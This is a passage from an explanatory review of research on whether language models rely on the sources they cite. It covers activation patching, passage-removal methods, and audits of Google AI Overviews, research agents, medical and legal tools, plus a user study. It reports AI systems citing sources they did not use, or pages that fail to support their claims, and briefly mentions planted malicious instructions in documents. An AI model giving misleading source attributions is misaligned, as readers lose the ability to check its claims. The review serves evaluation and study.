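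The control matters most for passages the answer already cites elsewhere. If a researcher counts a citation to such a passage anywhere in the new answer, the planted words appear to mislead the model 79% to 90% of the time. But the rate is 100% without the planted words, because the researcher chose passages the model had cited.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was about three points worse on the web questions. This makes sense, since the reward doesn't depend on which passage the agent cites. An improvement of a few points could have gone undetected, and the agents couldn't run their own searches in the experiment.

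In Khan and Bhuyan's main example, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the citation moved to that summary. They take this to mean that the model cited a source it hadn't used. They acknowledge that the result can be read differently, because the model was told to answer from the passages and the added words were in the one it cited. The summary already mentioned the Joker, so the added words brought it close to stating the answer. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how many cases were like this.

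### Looking inside a model as it cites

Researchers can't tell from inputs and outputs alone whether citing depends on reading, so some examine the model's internal calculations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about single facts. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and once with a distractor, a sentence of the same form about something else. They told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

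After the model writes "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", it can open a square bracket to start a citation or write a period to end the sentence. The researchers measured how strongly it preferred the bracket. They then used activation patching to find out which internal components caused the preference. As a model processes text, it stores a list of numbers, called activations, for every word at every layer. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. If $d$ is the preference for the bracket, the score for copying from the relevant run into the distractor run is

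$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{distractor}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{distractor}}}.$$

Suppose the preference is 3 with the relevant document and −3 with the distractor. If copying one component raises the preference from −3 to 0, the score is 3/6, which means the component restores half of the difference.

The question is identical in both runs, but the activations at the word "Uganda" in it differ because only one of the preceding documents mentions Uganda. Copying these activations from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. The model seems to mark the name as one that appeared in the document, and later layers seem to use that mark to determine whether to cite.

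Many of the model's components influence whether it cites. Disrupting one attention head (a component that moves information between words) removed more than 60% of the citing behavior, but restoring any single head recovered only about 10% to 30%. The activations at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most important, although van Dort and Heuss would have expected them to be if citing depended on having taken the answer from the document. They conclude that a shallow rule, running alongside the process that produces the answer, may determine whether the model cites.

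Name matching is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't show that the model didn't use the document. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so it could have read "Kampala" in the document and still used the matching name to decide whether to cite. The design also favors name matching as an explanation, because a distractor about another subject differs from the relevant document in the name it contains. A stronger test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. A model that only matches names should cite it anyway.

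The researchers then tried to correct citations by strengthening or weakening the components they had found:

- **Missing citations:** multiplying the output of the components that promote citing by 1.2 restored over 90% of them, with almost no effect on the answers.
- **Spurious citations:** multiplying the output of the components needed for citing by 0.6 removed 9 of 13, with a slight loss of accuracy.
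- **Several documents:** on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA that need more than one document, the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%.

The last result is a large relative gain, but nearly all the citations were still wrong by this strict measure. Some failed only because of their format, such as "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number. When the researchers strengthened the components across all the single-fact questions, both correct and spurious citations became more common. The components therefore seem to control how readily the model cites more than how well it chooses what to cite.

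These results come from one small model from 2024, and the patching used simple questions with a single sentence pattern, so findings about individual components may not carry over to other settings. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier research in which attention heads that favored the document and heads that favored memory switched roles when the conflict between document and memory changed slightly.

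### Removing passages

A more direct way to test reliance is to remove a passage and see whether the model still writes the same thing. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies the sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, a search for support may find nothing, but a contributive method should find the sentence that the model misread.

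Removing one passage at a time misses some cases of reliance. Suppose two passages, A and B, both report that atorvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol by 38%. The table gives invented probabilities that a model writes "38%":

| Passages the model receives | Model that has to read the figure | Model that remembers the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 98% | 98% |
| A only | 98% | 98% |
| B only | 98% | 98% |
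| Neither | 2% | 98% |

Removing A alone changes nothing for either model, and neither does removing B alone. They differ only when both passages are gone.

ContextCite deals with this by removing random sets of sentences. It doesn't generate new answers. It calculates how likely the model would be to write its original statement with those sentences missing. If $v_i$ is 1 when sentence $i$ stays and 0 when it goes, and $p(v)$ is the resulting probability, the method fits

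$$\log \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. In the example, the left side is about 3.9 when the probability is 98% and −3.9 when it is 2%. For the model that has to read the figure, the average is 3.9 with A and 0 without it, so A gets a weight of about 3.9, and so does B. For the model that remembers the figure, both weights are zero.

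ContextCite also pushes most sentences' weights to zero, because only a few sentences usually matter, so it needs fairly few trials. In one example, 32 trials, each removing random sentences, were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in documents, and ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But running 32 extra calculations for every answer takes a lot of computation, and the method requires access to the model's probabilities.

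Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, tried to get similar information without extra runs. OmniTrace adds up the attention that a model's later layers give to each passage, image or second of audio or video while the model writes a sentence. Attention does not prove influence, so the researchers tested the results by removing passages. They kept the answer fixed, replaced selected passages with blanks of the same length, and compared the drop in the answer's likelihood with the drop from blanking the same number of random passages.

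They also asked the models to cite their own sources. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the passages that OmniTrace selected had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the same number of passages that the model had cited. The ratio was 3.1 for audio, and there was no difference for video. Of 120 audio answers that cited a time span, 32 simply repeated the example span from the instructions.

The pattern was different for another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5. Its own citations to documents and video identified more influential material than OmniTrace did, but its audio citations did worse. For documents, the table shows how much more the average log-probability per token fell when the identified passages were hidden than when random passages were hidden. Higher numbers mean the identified passages mattered more.

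| Passages hidden | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B: whole answer | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B: one sentence | MiniCPM-o 4.5: whole answer | MiniCPM-o 4.5: one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited by the model | 0.184 | 0.349 | 0.267 | 0.907 |
| Selected by OmniTrace | 0.351 | 0.376 | 0.105 | 0.159 |
| Selected by removing each in turn | 0.368 | 0.404 | 0.451 | 0.736 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the models wrote new answers when asked for citations. The 1.7 comes from a separate comparison on the same answers. Still, the table makes the 1.7 look less damaging. The 1.7 applies to whole answers, but a citation normally belongs to one sentence, and for single sentences Qwen's own citations did nearly as well as OmniTrace. Every number in the first row is also above zero, so the cited passages influenced the answers more than random ones did.

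OmniTrace worked poorly for MiniCPM's documents because the useful attention was mostly in layers it didn't use. Its results came close to those from removing each passage in turn after the researchers used data from such removals to learn which attention heads to count. But a developer would have to repeat that training for each new model, and OmniTrace can't be used with models available only through an API.

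### Whether reliance matters

There is a good argument that readers shouldn't care whether a model used the passage it cites, as long as the passage supports the claim. A doctor who wants to know whether atorvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol by 38% can check the cited sentence, whether or not the model needed it. People cite this way too. A historian may write down a date from memory and look up a reference afterward, and readers still accept the reference if it contains the date.

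Wallat and colleagues disagree. They argue that people who know a model used a document can judge its answer by the document's credibility, and that a model answering from memory should leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. They worry that citing a document the model didn't use creates misplaced trust, but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured this effect properly for citations.

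For a claim that someone actually checks, the first argument seems right, because reading the passage shows whether it supports the claim.

 

Whether a model relies on the passages it cites matters more for predicting what it will do next. Suppose a hospital changes a dose in its guideline. A model that had been writing the old dose from memory would have passed every test of whether the guideline supported its claim until that day, because the old guideline gave the same dose. Afterward it might keep writing the old dose and cite the new guideline, and the error could go unnoticed until someone checked the citation.

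### When the document contradicts the model

Wallat and colleagues proposed testing whether a model relies on a cited document by altering the document, but left this to future work. Other researchers have run many such tests, mostly without asking for citations, and their results seem to conflict. According to *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), some studies found that models stick to their memory, while others found that they follow the document. How researchers alter the document partly explains the difference. Early tests swapped one name for another, and *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) attributes the models' reliance on memory to those crude swaps, since models readily accept false evidence that is coherent and convincing.

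A good test also needs questions the model can answer from memory, because otherwise the document has nothing to contradict. *FIDES* (2026) excludes questions the model gets wrong from memory. *MemoReason* (2026) builds its factual and fictitious documents from the same templates, so a difference in results can't come from one set being harder to read.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 questions, each with one sentence stating a false answer. In another condition, the model's own answer came first in the conversation, and the user then presented the false sentence as a new source. In a smaller test of 100 questions, the models were told which source to trust. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. The first two columns cover only the one-third of questions about the best-known subjects.

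| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When told to use only the document, all five models gave the document's false answer every time. RAG prompts usually contain a similar instruction, so for simple facts these models would probably write what the document says. If so, a misplaced citation would more often mean that the model chose the wrong passage to cite than that it answered from memory. No study here ran both kinds of test on the same model, so this is only a guess.

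The results also show that removal tests can miss a model's reliance on a document when the model can answer correctly without it. GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly with no document. Removing a document that gave the correct answer to one of these questions would not have changed the model's answer, so a removal test would have found no reliance. Yet GPT-5.5 adopted the document's false answer to 98% of these questions, even when the prompt reminded it of its earlier answer.

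Models can easily follow a one-sentence document with a wrong name, but other studies found that they followed documents less readily. In *Task Matters* (2025), models did worse when a document contradicted what they had learned, even when the task called for using only the document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes stable facts from those that change over time or are in dispute, and reports that a fact's popularity is not the best predictor of whether a document will change a model's answer.

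*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) comes closer to testing citations, because its agent cites the evidence it uses. When the researchers edited that evidence, the agent mostly kept its answer if the meaning was the same and changed it or declined to answer if the support was gone. For example, when they deleted the evidence for where a museum's founder was born, the agent stopped naming the city and replied that the evidence identified the founder but not her birthplace. The agent handled changes of scope, such as whom or what a statement applies to, less well. This is a concern in medicine, where a revised guideline may keep the same drug and dose but restrict them to fewer patients.

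Models shouldn't always follow the document either, because documents can be wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) mentions two answers that were faithful to their retrieved pages, but one came from a joke in a forum thread and the other from a satirical article. The paper also tested AdaCAD, a method that pushes models to rely more on the supplied text. On questions that the model could answer correctly from memory, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong documents, compared with 20% for the same kind of model without it. The paper's own method tells the reader both the document's answer and the model's answer from memory before it commits to one of them.

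## Audits of cited answers from search engines and research agents

In the experiments on reliance, researchers chose the documents that models received. Public search tools have to find their own pages on the open web, where many are irrelevant and some change within hours. Audits of these tools mostly measure whether the cited pages support the claims. Published failure rates range from about one in ten to well over half, partly because the auditors counted different things.

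### Four search engines in 2023

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) sent 1,450 queries to each of four generative search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit, how-to topics and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. The researchers collected the answers in February and March 2023, and 34 people judged them with the "according to" test.

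The two main scores are citation recall and citation precision, as in ALCE, but human annotators made the judgments and could recognize partial support. For recall, they excluded only sentences that made no statement about the outside world, such as "Would you like to learn more?" If several citations supported a whole sentence together but none did alone, each counted toward precision.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (out of 5) |
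|---|---|---|---|
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

About half of the sentences were fully supported by citations. YouChat lowered this average considerably because it often gave no citation, while the other three systems averaged 65%. NeevaAI declined to answer 23% of the queries, so its scores cover a slightly different set of queries.

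The engines whose answers seemed most useful tended to have the least accurate citations. The correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96 across only four engines. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains this pattern. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which made its citations accurate but sometimes left the question unanswered. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

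### One claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews

Those products are long out of date. The cited answers most people see today are probably Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary search results and reach more than 2 billion users. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026. They took the queries from Google's daily lists of trending searches in the United States and used a fresh browser with no history for each one. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of the searches (13.7%), but for 64.7% of those that were questions. The researchers saved each overview and downloaded the pages it cited, typically about eight.

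A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then checked the overviews in two steps. It first split each one into single facts that a reader could understand alone, which gave 98,020 claims from the 7,491 overviews that the researchers could check. It then compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited and gave it one of five labels:

| Label | Example claim | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
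|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won the Oscar for best original screenplay | The same fact | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | That time, but for the 2025 ceremony | 4.4% |
| Omitted | The ticket site AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | A flight that loops around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
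| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | 2023 on one page and 2024 on another | 1.4% |

Xu and colleagues count the last three labels as failures, which gives a failure rate of 11.0%. A stricter auditor would probably add some of the vague claims. For example, the 2025 ceremony ending at 10:30 doesn't establish anything about 2026. Counting all the vague claims would raise the rate to 15.4%.

Two annotators checked samples from both steps. Of the 1,379 claims the model extracted from 100 overviews, only 24 were faulty, but the model missed 273 facts, about one in six. In the paper's example, an overview lists four channels that will show the American football draft, and the extracted claims leave out ESPN. The annotators also relabeled 100 verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98 of them. They agreed with all 60 failure verdicts in that sample, so the judge seems to raise few false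 alarms. But they checked only 20 of the 82,933 claims it had labeled clear, too few to show how many unsupported claims it missed.

The audit itself may have caused some of the failures. The researchers didn't download pages from YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, which made up 14% of citations. Overviews that cited at least one such page contained 5,658 of the 9,449 omitted or incorrect claims. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, the failure rate would drop to about 5.3%. Xu and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, but it still includes claims whose sources had changed. In the "Climate" category, which consisted mostly of weather searches, only 48% of claims passed. Google takes its forecasts from a live feed, and the cited weather pages often showed different numbers by the time the researchers downloaded them. The category produced only 128 overviews, so correcting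 for this wouldn't change the total much.

The audit was also lenient in that it passed a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. The 11% therefore doesn't measure how often a reader who clicks the link beside a claim will find the claim there.

The queries also weren't typical of Google searches in general, because all were trending at the time and about half were about sports. Health claims had the highest pass rate of any category, at 94.8%, but they came from only 74 overviews.

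The results are much worse when counted by overview than by claim. At least one claim failed in 58.1% of the overviews. An average overview contains 13 claims, so if the failures were spread evenly, only about 22% of overviews would have had none, rather than 41.9%. A smaller group of overviews must therefore account for many of the failures. In 64 overviews, every claim failed.

The choice of unit may also explain an apparently conflicting result from the AI company Oumi. According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on a standard set of factual questions, and 91% of the answers were accurate when Google used its Gemini 3 model. Yet for 56% of the accurate answers, the cited sources didn't support the overview's claims. That figure counts answers, so it is more comparable to the 58.1% than to the 11%, though the near match is partly coincidence because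 the questions and checkers differed. TechSpot notes that Oumi relied on AI tools, which can also make mistakes, and that Google called the test flawed because it doesn't reflect what people search for.

### Research agents: working links, unsupported facts

A research agent runs many searches and writes a long report, so it has more chances to attach a claim to the wrong page. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents and scored each citation in their reports.

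The agents wrote in Markdown, a plain-text format with headings and links. A parser (software that breaks text into its structural parts) found the citations, such as bracketed numbers, footnotes and inline links. This step used no language model, so the same report always produces the same list of citations. The software then split the report into sentences and paired each one with its citations. If a citation came only at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to the passage's earlier uncited sentences.

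Next, the software downloaded every cited page, using a tool that can load pages built with JavaScript. Each pair of a sentence and a page then received three yes-or-no scores:

- **Link works:** the address returns a readable page.
- **Relevant content:** an LLM judge sees up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether it covers the same topic as the sentence.
- **Fact check:** an LLM judge decides whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. The pair fails if the page contradicts them or doesn't mention them, or if the judge is uncertain.

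| Model | Link works | Relevant content | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
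| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Links in the better models' reports nearly always lead to working pages on the right topic. But for 12 of the 14 models, fewer than 60% of the claim-source pairs passed the fact check. GPT-5 Mini ranked third from last, although it ranked first among the fourteen models tested on quoting clinical guidelines, where it was given the right section.

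The scoring is harsh in some respects. If a sentence cites two pages that each support half of it, both pairs will probably fail, whereas Liu and colleagues would have counted both citations as correct. Applying a citation to all the uncited sentences before it may also pair a page with sentences that the model didn't cite it for. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the fact-checking judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

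The sample may also be smaller than the 130 queries the paper describes. Some of the published percentages of queries that produced a cited report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 queries but possible with 30. If each model received 30 queries, Pixtral Large's scores come from only five reports.

The researchers then changed the maximum number of tool calls, which for these agents mostly means searches and page visits. The table shows the share of pairs that passed the fact check:

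| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, but the fact-check score fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues describe the average fall as about 42%, but it is 42 percentage points.

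The paper attributes the drop to information overload, meaning that a model with more pages to combine is more likely to mix them up. That is plausible, but an agent allowed more searches probably also writes a longer report with more detailed claims, and the experiment didn't hold the claims constant. GPT-5.4's score also fell unevenly, by 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, 9 between 10 and 100, and 20 between 100 and 150. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each score, and the starting score of 78.6% could rest on very few, since 11 correct pairs out of 14 would produce it. It is much safer to conclude that extra searching didn't improve the citations than to rely on the size of the drop.

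### Medical answers

SourceCheckup, an automated system that Wu, Wu and colleagues described in *Nature Communications* in April 2025, tests whether the sources cited in medical answers support the answers' statements. Xu and colleagues summarize the result as showing that 50% to 90% of statements lacked full support, across several models. That range probably refers to whole answers, since *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, describes the result as a share of answers. The difference is large, because a long answer lacks full support if even one of its statements does. The models tested are at least a year and a half old.

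A newer study suggests that medical citations are now better than that range implies, at least for testicular cancer. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT-4o in December 2024 and to ChatGPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. They asked for references after each answer, and two urologists compared each source with the claims it was meant to support.

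| | December 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate answers | 86.9% | 93.4% |
| Sources of high quality | 77.4% | 96.9% |
| Sources that fully supported their claims | 80.1% | 86.4% |
| Sources that partly supported them | 19.9% | 11.0% |
| Sources that gave no support | 0% | 2.6% |

The sources became much more reputable, but they supported the claims citing them only slightly more often, and that difference may be due to chance. Neither set contained a broken link or an invented reference. The six sources in 2026 that did not support their claims included a study comparing two doses of radiotherapy, which ChatGPT cited for a comparison between radiotherapy and monitoring without radiotherapy. Another was a US Food and Drug Administration page about regulating donated reproductive tissue, cited for advice on where to find a sperm bank.

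An answer could be correct even when it cited the wrong source. In 2024, ChatGPT presented rare complications of testicular implants as routine risks. The 2026 answer corrected this, but one of its sources didn't support the claims that cited it.

The urologists knew which year each answer came from, and this could have influenced their ratings. ChatGPT supplied the references only after a second request, so the study also can't show whether it had used those sources when it wrote the answers.

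### Legal research tools

Lawyers can buy search tools that write answers from databases of cases and statutes. LexisNexis advertised its tool as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that tool and two from Thomson Reuters with 202 questions they had publicly registered beforehand. Some questions came from practice bar exams, some asked about differences between courts, and some contained a false premise.

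Human graders marked an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They marked it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations for its main points.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
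| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

These rates can't be compared directly with Google's 11%, because they include false statements as well as bad citations, and one error was enough to fail a whole answer. Westlaw's answers also had more room for mistakes because they were longer, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

A fourth labeler, working only from the written instructions, agreed with the original grades on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

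The links led to real cases, so the advertised promise may well have been true in a narrow sense, but some of those cases held the opposite of what the tool claimed. Westlaw's tool stated that a lender taking possession of the collateral for a fraudulent loan counts as returning part of the money. It cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers*, which held that it doesn't.

In law, a cited opinion can support a claim word for word and still be a bad source because a later court has overruled it. Magesh and colleagues therefore required sources to be valid law as well as to support the claim. They also found that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and hides those it has flagged as bad law. If so, it removes citations from the claims a lawyer most needs to check.

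The study appeared in a law journal in 2025, but the researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024. LexisNexis has since released a new version of its tool, so the percentages are a poor guide to the tools lawyers use now.

### Identifying a news article

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a well-known March 2025 test of whether search tools can identify a source, rather than whether their claims are faithful to it. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, which made 1,600 queries across the eight tools. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

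The tools often gave a wrong answer instead of reporting that they couldn't find the article, and some gave made-up links. These faults matter, especially to publishers who want credit for their work, but the test didn't measure whether a source supports a claim. A tool could name the wrong newspaper for an excerpt and still cite suitable pages when answering a question. The researchers also criticized tools for citing republished copies of articles, although a faithful copy supports a claim as well as the original does.

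### Why a cited page may not support the claim

Sometimes the search finds nothing suitable and the tool answers anyway. Liu and colleagues think this is the main reason citation recall varied between types of question. It averaged 63.4% for old Google searches with a short answer on Wikipedia, but only 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions, which few web pages answer directly. In an extreme example, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it offered a real opinion by another judge. The plaintiff in that case was named Luther, which probably explains the match.

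Better search can't fix that example, because the right result doesn't exist. The tool has to decline to answer, as Ask Practical Law AI often did. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, so it had no suitable source for many of the questions.

*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports that, in tests on BBC news questions in February 2026, a model was also more likely to answer wrongly when the retrieved page lacked the necessary facts. But a model may still answer correctly from what it learned in training and cite the page anyway. This could be one reason so many accurate answers in Oumi's test had sources that didn't support them.

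In other cases the page did support the claim but has since changed or become unavailable. Onweller and colleagues tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that at most 6% of links failed, and some of those failed only because the page blocked the researchers' software. Changed content is harder to spot because the link still works. If a Google overview gives the chance of rain at 8 a.m. and the weather service updates its page at 9, a reader who clicks at 10 will see a different number and may conclude that Google made the first one up. A saved, timestamped copy of the page would let readers and auditors check whether it supported the claim.

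The tool may also have found a suitable page but cited a different one. The AI Overviews audit couldn't detect this error because it pooled all the cited pages, whereas Onweller and colleagues checked each page against the sentence that cited it. This difference in method probably explains part of the gap between their results, along with the differences in tools, questions and judges. Citing the wrong page is also the easiest fault to repair, since software can compare the claim with the other pages the tool retrieved and move the link.

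Moving the link doesn't help if none of the pages fully supports the claim. In the 2023 audit, one search engine generated the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had "captured the first direct image of an exoplanet" (a planet outside the solar system). The NASA page it cited reported only that researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. Both statements describe a first involving an exoplanet, so a reader who skims the page might think it supports the claim.

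The model may also misread the page. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognized players' full rights to the digital content they created in the online game *Second Life*, but in the cited opinion the court was only describing what the game's owner had announced. A lawyer who searched the opinion for the phrase would find it and could easily miss that the promise came from the owner.

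## PaperTrail: what readers do when shown the evidence

The auditors of public search tools found unsupported claims by comparing them with the cited pages. A link protects ordinary readers only if they make the same comparison and notice when the passage doesn't support the claim. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that does much of this comparison for the reader, and tested it with researchers at NASA. Participants trusted the model less when they used the interface, but they kept just as much of the model's text.

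### How PaperTrail compares an answer with its sources

PaperTrail answers questions about a set of scientific papers. Before anyone asks a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro lists each paper's claims, paragraph by paragraph. Each claim has to make a single point that a reader can understand on its own. Software then finds evidence for each claim by selecting sentences in the paper whose cosine similarity to the claim is above 0.75.

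When a researcher asks a question, Gemini writes an answer from the papers, and a separate step splits the answer into claims in the same way. The system selects the paper claims relevant to the question and pairs them with answer claims that mean the same thing. Suppose an answer about Mars bases includes the claim that larger crews cost less per person, but omits the papers' claim that larger crews need more spare parts. The claim about cost appears on a teal card with its evidence. The claim about spare parts appears on a red card under "Claims omitted from answer". An ordinary citation could not show this omission. A bar above the cards shows the share of relevant paper claims that the answer covers.

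The system also flags evidence in the answer if its similarity to the evidence selected from the papers is below 0.55. Like other similarity checks, this probably catches invented material better than it catches statements that reverse a paper's meaning.

The quality of the cards depends on how well the system extracts claims. In a test of extraction, the method found 88% of the claims that people had marked in biomedical abstracts and 62% of those in a set written by a model. The test didn't cover the matching step. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that users can't easily tell whether a claim lacks support because the model made an error or because the system missed something in the papers.

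### The study at NASA

The participants were scientists and research engineers who didn't know the four papers, all about exploring or settling Mars. Thirty-eight people finished the study, but the researchers excluded 12 for rushing, typing gibberish or reporting that delays had kept them from engaging with the system, which left 26.

Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that Gemini had written. One compared the four papers, and the other defended one of the papers against likely criticism from reviewers. Participants could ask the model questions as they worked, and the suggested time was 20 minutes per task. They used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface for the other, in random order. In the simpler interface, clicking a highlighted sentence in an answer also brought up the verbatim source text. The study therefore compares two kinds of link and can't show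 the effect of having links at all.

Trust came from a questionnaire about the model, with scores from 1 to 7. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft each participant kept. If $x$ is the list of words in the draft, $y$ is the list in the edited text, and $\text{LD}$ is the smallest number of words that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one into the other, then

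$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{LD}(x, y)}{\max(|x|, |y|)}.$$

Common words such as "the" don't count. A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing.

| | Simpler interface | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
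| Clicks on source features | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.137 |

(The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the interfaces had the same effect.)

Trust fell by about half a point, while reliance barely changed. People who trusted the model more also edited less with the simpler interface (a correlation of 0.57), but not with PaperTrail (0.06).

Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a gap between trust and behavior, and blame it mostly on time pressure and a difficult interface. The participants' comments fit that explanation. More than half mentioned the time limit, and one wrote that the short time had made them depend on the AI more and check it less. New questions took about 90 seconds to answer, and another participant found the nested windows too cluttered for a small laptop.

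The study may not have measured the right behavior, though. PaperTrail annotated the model's answers to questions, but the reliance score is based on edits to the draft, which had no annotations. To use the annotations to improve the draft, a participant had to ask about a doubtful point, read the cards and then correct the text. The score also counts how much a participant edited, regardless of whether the edits improved the draft. In a draft with 150 countable words, someone who corrects a single wrong word scores 0.99, while someone who changes 40 words for style scores 0.73. A participant who checked everything and found no errors would score 1, the same as one who checked nothing.

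The drop in trust is also hard to interpret. People who found PaperTrail harder to use also trusted the model less (a correlation of 0.73), so some of the drop may reflect annoyance with the interface. Lower trust is also an improvement only if people had trusted the answers too much, which the study didn't test.

### Whether citations raise trust

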